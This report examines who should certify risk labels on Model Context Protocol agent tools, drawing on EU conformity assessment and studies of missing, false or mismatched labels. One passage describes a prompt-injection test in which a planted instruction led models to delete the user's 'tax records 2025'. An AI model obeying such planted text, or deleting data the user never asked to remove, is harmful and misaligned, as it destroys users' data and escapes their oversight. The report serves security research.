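# Who should certify the risk class of tools that AI agents can call

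## Agent tools, their risk labels and how products are certified

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so it can act as well as write. A tool is a function the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a file, a database or an email account. Developers commonly connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, counted 29,242 code repositories in the protocol's official registry, an open list of programs that offer tools.

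Each tool can carry a label on which its maker declares whether the tool only reads, may destroy data or reaches outside systems. Some agent applications rely on that label to skip human approval, so a wrong label can let a harmful call through before anyone has seen it. Who should vouch for the label is a new question for software agents, but regulators of physical products have long dealt with it. Since the 1990s, European regulators have had rules on when the maker of a medical device may vouch for it alone and when someone else must check it.

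### One tool call from start to finish

Two programs take part in a call besides the model. The server offers the tools and describes each of them. The host is the application the user works in, for instance a coding assistant or a chat program; it runs the model and forwards the model's calls. (The specification often addresses "clients", the components inside a host that hold the connection to each server. Their duties fall to the host in practice.)

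Suppose a user has installed a server that manages files, and asks the agent to delete some old drafts. Under the current specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the host first requests the server's list of tools. The server returns an entry for each one, with a name such as `delete_file`, a description in ordinary language, the arguments the tool needs (here, a file path) and any labels the author supplied. The model uses these descriptions and the user's request to pick `delete_file` and fill in a path.

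At this point, the model has only requested the file's deletion. The host then forwards the request, blocks it, or shows the user a dialog and waits for a response. If the host forwards the request, the server runs its code, deletes the file and returns a result to the model through the host.

The pause before forwarding matters because the model can choose badly. It may have misread the task, or an attacker may have planted an instruction in a document it read, which is called prompt injection. The host can prompt the user before it forwards the call, or the server can send a question partway through the call for the host to relay to the user. The specification leaves open whether the server should proceed or refuse when the host cannot relay the question.

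The Model Context Protocol (2026) description of the architecture makes the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements. Under the protocol, there "should" always be a person able to deny a call, but in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation, and the protocol prescribes no particular form of approval. The company or volunteers who build the host decide how strictly it enforces consent.

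A small test by Yao and colleagues illustrates how much this leaves to the host, because the same tool with the same label required approval in some programs but not in others. They built a dummy server with a `delete_note` tool, left every setting at its default and asked agents to delete a note titled "old draft". The coding agent opencode and four developer kits deleted the note without asking for approval. Two other coding agents, Crush and Codex CLI, showed an approval dialog when a user was present, and cancelling it stopped the call before it reached the server. The missing dialog did no damage in this test because the user wanted the note deleted.

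### The four labels and what their absence means

In MCP, the labels are called "annotations". The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced them, and they appear with each tool in the server's list. Apart from a display title, there are four, each true or false, and all are optional. The last column below gives the values an honest author would set for a `delete_file` tool that works on the user's disk.

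| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default if missing | Honest value for `delete_file` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment | false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, beyond merely adding | true | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open set of outside entities, as a web search does | true | false |

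The second and third hints have meaning only when `readOnlyHint` is false. This is logical, because a tool that changes nothing can hardly destroy anything, but it means that an author who wrongly sets `readOnlyHint` to true also makes the warning about destruction irrelevant. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, strictly defines a read-only tool as one that does not create, update or delete data in any system.

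`openWorldHint` leaves more room for judgement, so two careful people could honestly label the same tool differently. The software engineer Marc Nuri maintains a server for Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, and labels its tools open-world because the cluster is external to the server. Under OpenAI's guidance for plugin makers, which Nuri (2025) cites in *MCP Tool Annotations*, a private workspace is not open-world merely because another company hosts it.

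A host that follows the defaults must assume that an unlabelled tool may change things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. As Nuri observes, an omission can never make a tool look safer than it is to such a host. A missing label gives the host no information, and one of the two possible errors is much worse than the other. Wrongly treating a weather lookup as dangerous makes the user click through one needless dialog, whereas wrongly treating `delete_file` as harmless may lose the user's file for good.

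The pessimistic defaults also give authors a reason to fill in the labels, since users face fewer interruptions when a tool is marked read-only with `readOnlyHint`. This is true even when the label is wrong, so an author whose users complain about dialogs can stop the complaints by understating the tool's risk, and the protocol does nothing to prevent it.

### The trusted-server rule and the objection to it

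MCP's one firm rule on risk labels is that hosts must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol schema of July 2026 repeats an older warning that hosts should never base decisions about tool use on an untrusted server's labels. The rule is needed because a tool's label is separate from its code, and although the same author usually writes both, no step in the protocol compares them. An author can therefore mark `delete_file` as read-only, and the tool will still delete files.

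According to a March 2026 post on the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers questioned the labels while they were still a proposal. He thought the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but asked what a host could do with such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". In the same discussion, Basil Hosmer went further and argued that hosts should ignore everything an untrusted server declares about its tools, even the display title. The designers compromised by calling every label a hint, telling hosts to distrust hints by default, and letting each host decide how much weight to give a particular server's hints.

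The objection matters most for labels that claim low risk, such as `readOnlyHint: true`, because a host acts on them by removing a safeguard. Somebody has to vouch for those claims. There is little need to vouch for `destructiveHint: true`, since a false one from an unknown server leads the host to show an unnecessary warning and the user loses a few seconds.

The blog post argues that if a proposed label is valuable only when it is true, its proposer really wants a contract that access controls or the software running the tool can enforce, and a hint is the wrong instrument. By that standard, `readOnlyHint`, the most consequential label in MCP, is already used as a contract without being enforced as one, since skipping a dialog because of it makes sense only if it is true. The post answers that hints can still be one input among several in a system that checks them against other signals,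 and that hard guarantees should come from elsewhere, such as a sandbox that keeps the tool away from the user's files. That is a fair answer for a company with a security team, but it helps less where the hint is the only signal a host consults.

The compromise also shifted the difficulty, because a host now needs a way to tell which servers are trusted. Most hosts treat installation as the sign of trust, according to the Model Context Protocol blog, and Nuri describes the same practice in an October 2026 update. A user who clicks "install" therefore vouches for every label on the server, probably without having read any of them. A firm that runs its own servers for its own staff knows much more about what it is trusting, but few hosts distinguish between the two cases.

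An interest group that includes people from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Cloudflare and Anthropic is still discussing proposed labels, including a `trustedHint`. As of October 2026, the protocol's maintainers had accepted none of them, and the four hints and their defaults were the same as in March 2025.

### Conformity assessment and the CE marking

Makers of physical products also describe their own goods, and buyers have trouble checking those descriptions. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets the rules for its class, and specialists sort it by who does the assessing.

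In first-party assessment, the maker examines its own product. ProductIP's *Conformity assessment modules*, a guide to the European procedures, treats "first party attestation" and "self declaration" as synonyms. A tool author who fills in the four MCP hints is making a first-party declaration but, unlike a European manufacturer, does not have to keep technical documentation to support it.

Second-party assessment is done by someone with an interest in using the product, typically a customer auditing a supplier. A bank that reads a server's code before letting its employees' agents call it is a second party. A host company that reviews servers for the directory it offers its users is close to a second party, because it did not make the tool but its application will forward the calls.

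Third-party assessment comes from a body that neither makes the product nor intends to use it. An assessor can be independent in this sense even if the maker pays it.

The CE marking appears on goods sold in the European Economic Area, from machinery to hearing aids. *How are medical devices regulated in the European Union?* (French-Mowat and Burnett, 2012) describes it as the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets the relevant legislation and has undergone any assessment the law requires. Many shoppers probably mistake this declaration for official approval. According to the European Commission, the manufacturer carries out the assessment, draws up the documentation, signs the declaration of conformity and affixes the mark. The product can then circulate freely across the area.

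For many products the maker does all this alone. For riskier ones the law requires a notified body, a certifier, usually private, that an EU member state has designated to assess a given kind of product and has notified to the European Commission. The maker chooses the notified body and pays it. According to the European Union's *CE marking* guidance, when a notified body has taken part in the procedure, its four-digit number must appear beside the CE marking. Buyers can therefore tell whether a certifier was involved or the mark rests on the maker's word alone. The MCP label format has fields for a title and four hints, but none to identify anyone who checked them.

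Competent authorities are the national regulators that supervise device makers and the market. They do not normally approve each device before sale. In the system that French-Mowat and Burnett described, they also designated the notified bodies. The Medical Devices Regulation, which has since replaced the directives of that time, allows a member state to give oversight of notified bodies to a separate authority.

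### Three jobs inside the word "certify"

Certifying a tool's risk class can mean any of three jobs: assigning the class, checking the assignment, or checking the product after approval. Different people can do each job, as often happens with medical devices. The following sections are organised around these three jobs.

Assigning the class means deciding which category of danger a product belongs to. Ireland's competent authority, the HPRA, holds medical device manufacturers responsible for classifying their products correctly under the Regulation's rules (*Qualification and classification of medical devices*). The class then determines the product's route to market. For agent tools, the server's author assigns the class by setting the hints.

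Checking the assignment means that someone other than the maker asks whether the class is right. In both systems, the maker picks the class, and the class determines how much outside scrutiny the product gets. A maker can therefore benefit from understating a product's risk, and doing so also reduces the scrutiny that could reveal the error. A manufacturer that places a device in the basic form of the lowest class needs only its own declaration before selling it, so no notified body sees the device or can notice that it belonged in a higher class. Likewise, an author who marks a tool read-only removes the dialog in which a user might have noticed that the tool deletes files.

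A tool can be correctly classified and still be unsafe. `delete_file` with `destructiveHint: true` is accurately labelled, but it can still wipe out a year's work. The label is meant to ensure that someone is asked before the tool runs.

Device makers have to monitor experience with their products after approval. Under the older directives, every year notified bodies also audited the documentation and quality systems of the makers they certified, and they could visit unannounced. Tools need checks after approval more than most devices do, because they change faster. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server's list of tools may change at any time, and in the specification's example a host may reuse its copy of the list for only five minutes before fetching a new one. The operator of a remote server can also replace the code behind a tool without changing its name, description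 or any of its four hints, so a reviewer comparing its current label with an earlier one would not detect the change.

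## What tool labels decide and how often they are missing or wrong

Most hosts run a tool without checking its label, so a false label does much less harm now than it would if hosts followed the protocol's design. Researchers have good counts of missing labels but only indirect evidence about false ones.

### What hosts do with a label

According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog, the most common use of tool labels is deciding when to ask for confirmation. In the blog's examples, a host also retries tools labeled idempotent after a failure and checks the output of tools labeled open-world more carefully. Adoption was uneven, though. No MCP client let users filter tools by label, and none showed the labels in its approval dialogs.

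Yao and colleagues examined the source code of 41 open-source hosts to see how they handle tool calls by default. The sample is weighted toward popular projects. It includes 25 applications, such as coding agents and chat programs, and 16 developer kits for building agents. An AI coding agent traced the path of an ordinary tool call in each host. A second agent from a different vendor independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same outcome on all 20.

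Of the 41 hosts, 32 have no approval step in a default setup. These are all 16 developer kits and 16 of the 25 applications, including Cline, Goose and LibreChat. Seven hosts ask the user before ordinary calls. Qwen Code leaves the decision to a language model that classifies the call, and only the coding agent Codex CLI bases the decision on tool labels.

Codex CLI skips its confirmation dialog when a tool's author has marked it non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. It shows the dialog for a `delete_file` tool that is honestly labelled or has no labels. But if the author sets both `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` to false, Codex CLI deletes the file without asking the user. VS Code, which Yao and colleagues count among the seven hosts that ask, also skips the prompt for tools marked read-only.

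A destructive label made no difference for 39 of the 41 hosts on the path the researchers traced. Some of these hosts ask the user for confirmation with or without the label, and the rest ignore it.

The same team tested the consequences by connecting five low-cost models to their dummy note server through four of the developer kits. The user again wanted only "old draft" deleted, but this time the agent had to list the notes first, and the list contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. In one version of the server, the delete tool carried an accurate destructive label and had no other protection. The models attempted the planted deletion 180 times on that version, and every attempt succeeded. The tax records survived there only when the model didn't try to delete them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never tried, while GPT-4o-mini tried in all 80 of its runs.

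Approval steps also seem uncommon outside this set of popular hosts. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) found a blocking approval step in 37.2% of the MCP client applications they collected from GitHub (*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, cited by Yao and colleagues). They counted an application if its code contained such a step, whether or not the step ran by default.

In some company settings, a tool's read-only status determines whether an agent can use it at all, not just whether a dialog appears. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use*, a guide for administrators, explains how to write a policy that denies agents access based on an attribute that records whether a tool only reads data. A tool wrongly marked read-only would pass the policy, possibly with no user present to notice. GitHub offers a similar read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had switched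 on by March 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

### How many destructive calls run without approval

A server can also ask the user to confirm a call, so the host's behaviour alone does not determine whether a person sees it. To measure servers and hosts together, Yao and colleagues needed a sample of tools that really are destructive. They took 1,000 Python, TypeScript and JavaScript repositories from the official registry, made up of the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 drawn at random from the rest. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in them and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, based on verbs such as "delete" or "send" in the name, existing labels, the wording of the description and confirmation code.

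The researchers sampled 366 of the flagged tools. Two language models from different companies classified each one from its source code, and a third model settled disagreements. Their instructions defined a tool as destructive if it could delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, with an effect that is hard to undo. The models classified 269 of the 366 tools as destructive.

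The two models agreed 89% of the time on whether a tool was destructive (a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two people then judged 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They felt sure about 56 and matched the models on 51 of those. In all five disagreements, the models had called an action destructive when the people considered it reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Correcting for this would cut the count of destructive tools by about 12%, which is tolerable for a headline figure but matters for the smaller percentages below.

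An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own (95% interval 82% to 95%). About 70% of destructive tools have neither a confirmation step nor a destructive label, and 20% have only the label. Some server authors deliberately leave confirmation to the host. The project behind one server for QGIS, a mapping program, skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but most hosts in the study do not gate these calls.

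Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 tools with each host and checked whether anything would require a person to approve the call. Nothing would require approval in 60.7% of pairs with the 25 applications. The share rises to 74.9% across all 41 hosts because every developer kit ships with approval switched off.

These percentages depend heavily on which hosts are included. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the figure for applications fell to 47.5%, although they had to rely on documentation for those seven. The calculation also gives every host equal weight, regardless of how many people use it, so 60.7% is not the chance that a given user's agent deletes something unasked.

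### What would happen if hosts followed the labels

Yao and colleagues also recalculated the outcome under different defaults. In one version, every host relays the questions that servers send. In another, every host asks the user unless the author has marked the tool read-only or non-destructive, as a host would if it followed the specification's pessimistic defaults. The figures below are for the 25 applications.

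| Default in every host | Destructive pairs with no approval | Harmless pairs in which the user is asked |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Relay the server's questions | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Ask unless the label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 82.6% |

Relaying questions achieves little because few destructive tools send any. Asking by default closes most of the gap and gives the same result, 5.4%, for all 41 hosts, because their existing defaults no longer matter. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that their authors labeled read-only or non-destructive. The host follows the label and does not ask, so it would have to distrust the label to catch these calls.

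The true remainder is probably larger, because the rule-based program misses most destructive tools, often because developers registered them in unusual ways. In 40 repositories whose tools the researchers listed in full, the program had flagged only 54 of 319 destructive tools. When the researchers added the missed tools, the remainder across all 41 hosts rose to 10.6%. This is a lower bound because they had to assume that any tool the program never found has no label and would therefore trigger a dialog.

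Even the 10.6% figure understates how often authors mislabel a destructive tool when they label it at all, because most destructive tools have no label. About 20% of destructive tools carry only the correct warning, roughly twice the share with a label that removes the dialog. So perhaps one in three labelled destructive tools would count as mislabelled under the study's definition. The interval around the 20% runs from 6% to 44%, which makes this ratio too uncertain to be much of an estimate, though it is a reason to investigate.

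Under the stricter default, users would face a dialog for 82.6% of the pairs with harmless tools in the last column of the table, up from 32.5%, largely because the tools' developers had not declared them safe. These tools are not typical of all harmless tools, because the program had flagged them as suspicious before the models cleared them. Yao and colleagues counted whether a dialog appears but did not measure whether anyone reads it. People who see that many dialogs probably read fewer of them.

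A host could also trust only `readOnlyHint` and ask the user about every other tool. Yao and colleagues point out that this would catch tools that falsely declare `destructiveHint: false`, but users would see even more dialogs. It would not catch a destructive tool that its author has marked read-only.

### How many tools have no label

The largest count comes from Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. They copied the official registry on 27 July 2026 and asked all 9,234 servers with a remote address for their lists of tools. About half, 4,838, returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. The researchers recorded the labels exactly as the servers sent them and never called a tool.

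On this count, 26.0% of tools have no label and 61.7% have all four. But a single publisher runs 1,274 of the servers that answered and supplies 45% of the tools, all of them fully labelled. Without that publisher, 47.2% of tools have no label and 30.3% have all four.

The same publisher accounts for most of the apparently careful labelling. Nearly 40% of all tools in the census carry the same combination of labels: read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. Excluding that publisher's tools, the share falls to 7.3%. Most of those labels evidently came from a template. They may well be correct, since a publisher with thousands of similar lookup tools can describe them all the same way, but they don't show that anyone considered each tool individually.

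The census covers only servers that their operators run remotely. For software that users install on their own machines, Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 packages at random from 7,258 active ones written for JavaScript's main package store and tried to start each once, without repairs or passwords. Only 195 started, and 1,626 of their 2,766 tools (58.8%) had no label.

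| Sample | Tools | Share with no label |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers (Trofimov and Novikov) | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random local packages (Afsar) | 2,766 | 58.8% |

The share of tools found unlabelled depends on how researchers choose servers. An earlier run of Afsar's instrument found 41.5% of tools unlabelled on a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers. Afsar concludes that such sets make labels look more common than they are across the ecosystem, because reference servers tend to have them. Labels were rarer in a sample chosen by popularity alone. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,856 tools from 100 servers picked from GitHub searches ranked by stars, and only 325 of the tools (17.5%) had annotations. The team was gathering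 vulnerability reports in February 2026, so its tool data may be several months older than the other two counts, and developers may have added labels since.

Afsar also found that, of the 194 working servers with at least one tool, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. (An earlier, unreleased run found four servers with partial labels, and Afsar does not explain the difference.) Whether a tool is labelled therefore seems to depend more on the author's habits, or perhaps the framework the author used, than on the tool itself. This should make the gaps somewhat easier to fill, because a directory or framework that persuades one author to add labels will usually get them for a whole server.

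Labels that warn the user are rare. In the census by Trofimov and Novikov, `destructiveHint` appears on 65.8% of tools, but most of those tools are also labelled read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 3.1% of tools are labelled as performing a destructive operation. In the 40 repositories that Yao and colleagues listed in full, 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) were destructive. The two studies cover different sets of tools and use different definitions, so the gap between 3% and 21% does not measure how often labels are false. Much of the gap must come from unlabelled tools, which a careful host treats as destructive anyway.

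### Whether descriptions match the code

Checking whether labels are true requires comparing what a tool's author declares with what its code does, not just counting labels. The large comparisons so far have used the tools' ordinary-language descriptions instead of the four hints, so they are indirect evidence about labels.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, built DCIChecker to detect mismatches between a tool's description and its code. For each tool, it gathers the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, the helper functions up to three calls deep, and any sensitive operations such as sending data over the network. It then prompts a language model twice with the description and the code, once to judge whether they are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers differ, DCIChecker uses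 a third prompt to weigh the reasons behind each and decide between them.

The researchers ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. It reported a mismatch in 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools, or 11.20% of the 17,030 that had a usable description to check. Although 35% of servers had at least one mismatch, about 8% of servers produced 60% of the cases.

Some kinds of mismatch matter much more than others for a risk label. The table uses the researchers' example and adds what each mismatch would mean for the hints. Unless noted, the tool's description reads "Search local files by name".

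| Mismatch | What the code does | Consequence for the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Also searches cloud storage | A closed-world label may be false |
| Overclaimed function | Searches only local files, though the description promises cloud files too | Usually none |
| Misclaimed function | Deletes the file | A read-only label is false |
| Ambiguous description ("Process local files") | Searches by name | The description cannot confirm any label |
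| Heavy resource use | Indexes the whole disk first | None for the indexing load itself |
| Undeclared state change | Alters the folder's permissions | A read-only label is false |
| Data leak | Uploads the search terms to another server | A closed-world label may be false |

Overclaiming, where a tool does less than its description promises, is the most common type, at 35.4% of the mismatches, but the risk label of such a tool may still be accurate. Undeclared side effects (the last three rows of the table) make up 24.8%, or roughly 470 tools. The 9.93% mismatch rate is a poor estimate of the rate of false labels because it includes many mismatches that no label covers and leaves out tools with an accurate description and a false label.

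Even overclaiming can be dangerous when the missing feature is a safeguard. One tool that Shi and colleagues inspected submits orders to a financial exchange. According to its description, the tool asks for the user's explicit approval first, but the code submits the order directly. Another tool, which converts PDF files to text, was described as working locally, but its code uploaded the file to an outside service.

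To test the detector, the researchers checked 400 of its verdicts by hand, half of them "consistent" and half "inconsistent". Of the 200 reported mismatches, 192 were real, a precision of 96.0%. The detector missed 5 mismatches among the 200 tools it judged consistent, so it caught 192 of 197, a recall of 97.46%. The model found fewer than half of the real mismatches when given only the prompt that asks about consistency, while the opposite prompt alone found all of them but raised many more false alarms.

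The recall figure is too high for the ecosystem as a whole, where the detector passed about eight times as many tools as it reported. If it misses a mismatch in 5 of every 200 tools it passes, it missed about 380 in the full set. Recall would then be closer to 83%, and about 13% of the described tools would have a mismatch. This adjustment is based on only five misses, so the same test is consistent with a recall anywhere between roughly 68% and 94%.

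Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, had earlier compared servers with their documentation using a detector called MCPDiff. It uses a language model to list the features in the code and those in the README and manifest files, then calculates the share of the code's features that also appear in the documents. Of 10,240 servers, 1,079 had documents that covered between 40% and 80% of their features, and 314 had documents that covered less than 40%. Together these are about 13.6% of the servers.

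One of their cases comes close to a false read-only claim. The documentation for the zerops-mcp server described a read-only connection to GitHub, but the code contained an `updateUser` function that changes user information. The documentation for another server, longport-mcp, which gives access to a trading service, omitted the functions that submit and cancel orders. This omission is weaker evidence than it seems, because a README can leave out `submit_order` while the list of tools that the host reads still includes it.

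Li and colleagues measured something narrower than Shi and colleagues, despite the similar percentages. MCPDiff scores whole servers and is designed to ignore overclaiming, and its developers don't report precision or recall. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, their version caught 90 of the 197 confirmed mismatches.

The MCPDiff results cast some doubt on popularity and official status as grounds for trust. The worst mismatches were rarer among servers with more stars, but so were complete matches, which fell from 53.5% of servers with fewer than ten stars to 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999. This may be because larger projects have more functions than their READMEs list. Of the 41 servers in the category "Official", 14 fell into the two lowest grades. That group is small, but it gives hosts little reason to trust official servers without checking them.

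### Disagreement over the word "destructive"

A label can also fail because its author and the host understand it differently. The Model Context Protocol blog contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead defines a destructive tool as one that performs irreversible actions. Yao and colleagues count sending messages and moving money as destructive.

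These definitions classify some common tools differently. Sending an email deletes nothing, so under the protocol's wording an honest author could set `destructiveHint: false`. Yao and colleagues would count the tool as destructive because nobody can take the email back, and would count its label as one that wrongly removes the dialog. They do not say how many such cases their 5.4% includes, so some of those labels may be correct under the protocol's definition. If the author had marked the tool open-world, Codex CLI would still ask before sending the email, but the simpler rule in the recalculation would let it go out without a dialog.

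Templates can spread one reading of an unclear term to many servers. The documentation for the web framework Nuxt offers ready-made labels for tools that create, update and delete records. It marks the delete tool destructive and the update tool non-destructive, although an update normally overwrites existing data and so is not an additive change. A developer could copy this template without being careless, and Codex CLI would then run the update tool without asking, because the template also marks it closed-world.

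Careful people and models do not fully agree on which tools are destructive, even when they share a definition. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), a test of how models call functions, ran 128 functions, compared the stored data before and after, and found that 49 of them change it. Four annotators, two of them language models, then judged whether each of the 49 was destructive, and they were unanimous on 38 (a kappa of 0.75). A test can largely settle whether a tool changes data, but deciding whether the change is destructive takes a more exact rule than the present hint supplies.

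### Mistakes, lies and what each study can detect

Tool authors can mislabel a tool by honest mistake even when the definition is clear. Li and colleagues give the example of a function that looks up a user's profile and also records the time of the visit. Its author probably thinks of it as a query and would mark it read-only, but that label is false under the protocol's strict definition because the function updates stored data. Tool authors also change code without updating its description, which Shi and colleagues give as one ordinary cause of mismatches.

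The studies above can find some contradictions between labels and code, but none can establish why the author made them, because a lie may produce the same code and the same false label as a mistake.

| Study | Missing label | Honest mistake | Ambiguous definition | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | Yes | No | No | No |
| Afsar | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yao and colleagues | Yes, for destructive tools | Only a destructive tool marked safe | Indirectly, where coders disagree | Same evidence as a mistake |
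| Shi and colleagues | No, only missing descriptions | In descriptions | Only vague descriptions | Same evidence as a mistake |
| Li and colleagues | No | Undisclosed features in documents | No | Same evidence as a mistake |

None of these teams set out to compare the four annotations with the underlying code across a large sample of tools. The 5.4% figure from Yao and colleagues comes closest, but it covers only one direction of error, in tools that the coders had already judged destructive. It does not measure how many harmless tools carry an unnecessary warning. DCIChecker would have to check for something different to make this comparison, and it is weakest at detecting vague descriptions. On artificial test cases, it recognised 26 of 40 ambiguous descriptions, compared with 237 of 240 for the other six types.

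It is unknown how often tool labels are deliberately false. Yao and colleagues assume that the server is honest, and Shi and colleagues count mismatches between a tool's description and its code regardless of intent. In one of Shi and colleagues' cases, a tool is described as only echoing a message, but its code adds a secret key from the machine's settings to the reply. That could be theft, or a programmer could have added the line for testing and forgotten to remove it.

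Deliberately false labels would also be harder to find than these cases suggest. Someone who labels a tool that deletes data as read-only can write a matching description, so a reviewer has to examine the code or the tool's behaviour to find the contradiction. A remote server's code may not be available, and even a public repository may not match what the operator runs. Afsar found that servers available only remotely grew from 42.6% of the registry on 14 July 2026 to 49.7% on 22 August.

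## What an outside assessor can establish about a tool

A certificate that calls a tool "read-only" could mean that the tool's description mentions no changes, that its published code makes none, or that nothing changed during fifty test calls. A user who sees the certificate will probably assume that the tool can never change anything, which none of these checks establishes. An assessor therefore has to state which of four possible things was examined.

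| Object | Evidence | Who can get it | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The tool's name, description, arguments and hints | Usually anyone who can connect to the server | Whether the labels fit the description |
| Source code | A repository or published package | Anyone, if the author publishes it | What that version of the tool can do |
| Running server | Replies to calls, and changes in files or accounts | Anyone who can install it, or who has an account on a remote one | What the tool did in the calls tested |
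| Risk in a particular use | The other connected tools, the data within reach and the user's task | The user, the user's employer and the host | Whether a call could do serious harm there |

### Local packages and remote servers

An assessor can download a local package, examine one fixed version and compute a digital fingerprint of it. If the certificate names that fingerprint, a host can check that the user is installing the same files. This works less well when the package merely passes requests to an online service, because the assessor sees only the part of the program that runs locally.

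An assessor of a remote server sees only its replies and has to infer the code behind them. The operator can replace that code the day after the assessment, or run different code for an account that looks like a tester's. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to the protocol, that MCP requires no cryptographic proof of a server's identity or of the integrity of its content. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found no tool definitions in any of the official registry's 72,606 version records, and found that 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of those moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a host can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

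Some remote servers do not last long enough to certify. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 41.6% of the confirmed internet-facing servers had disappeared within three days.

An outside assessor often has no published code to inspect. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, counted 3,007 servers in the official registry, 16.0% of the total, that offered a remote address but neither a package nor a repository. Testing from outside also has ethical limits, since a call to a live server may have real effects. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) covered only the opening exchange of messages, called no tools, and could examine only seven open servers more closely. A certifier with a contract could demand the code and a test environment, but would still have to trust the operator to run the code it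 had shown.

### Reading the declaration

The easiest method is to read only what the server declares. Zhang and colleagues tested this with MCPSEC, a program that gives a language model the names, descriptions and arguments of a server's tools. The model predicts how data flows through each tool and whether an attacker could plant instructions in what the tool returns. It then rates each suspect tool on four scales: how much of the outside text arrives unchanged, how easily an attacker can write that text, whether the output can carry instructions, and whether the server filters them out.

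MCPSEC flagged 143 of 177 tools from 20 popular servers. Both MCPSEC and members of the research team rated those 143 tools from the declarations alone, and their ratings matched 83.6% of the time on average. Matching ratings can still be wrong, because both were based on the same declarations. When the human raters rechecked three of the scales against the source code, agreement on those fell from about 82.5% to 66.4%. The descriptions gave a tool's purpose but often left out the form of its output.

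None of the four scales corresponds to an MCP hint, so the 83.6% figure does not measure the accuracy of tool labels. The drop is still a reason for caution about checking labels by comparing them with descriptions. MCPSEC also caught 94 of the 95 tools in which the team confirmed a weakness, but it flagged 81% of all the tools. The team could not rule out weaknesses in the rest, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. At $1.65 per server, MCPSEC is better suited to deciding what to examine first.

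In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort tools by what they do, such as deleting, sending or spending, and simulated a rule that blocks one category at a time. The rule failed to block 14% of the tools that belonged in the blocked category. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels from one run to the next. Yan tested only ordinary tool descriptions, not ones written to deceive.

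### Reading the code

An assessor who reads a tool's code does not have to rely on its author's description, but automated scanners raise many false alarms. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 distinct servers and used AI agents to repair faulty installations, which left more than 37,000 that they could run and observe. Existing security scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real. The scanners also gave inconsistent results. A certifier that rejected every flagged server would reject nearly all of them, so these alerts hardly help to separate good servers from bad ones.

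A scanner's precision varies greatly with what it looks for. Kraishan's scanner searches code for suspicious text patterns, and 56% of the 294 alerts that Kraishan checked were real. The share was 93% for software components without a fixed version, which a program can spot in a single line. It was 17% for command injection, which requires working out whether a piece of text ever reaches the system's command line. No second person labeled the alerts. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), 37 of 41 flagged servers were correctly flagged under a narrow test, which required a tool's input to reach a dangerous function without any check on the way.

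All these scanners look for flaws that an attacker could exploit, not for false labels. A `delete_file` tool with flawless code can still carry a read-only hint. To check that hint, a reader has to follow every path through the program to its end, so simple pattern matching would probably do about as badly as it does on command injection. DCIChecker's 96% precision suggests that a model that compares code with descriptions does much better. Shi and colleagues also ran two dedicated MCP scanners on the 197 mismatched tools they had confirmed by hand. Agent Scan flagged 50 of them and MCP-Shield 21, so a clean result from such a scanner is weak evidence that a tool does what its author claims.

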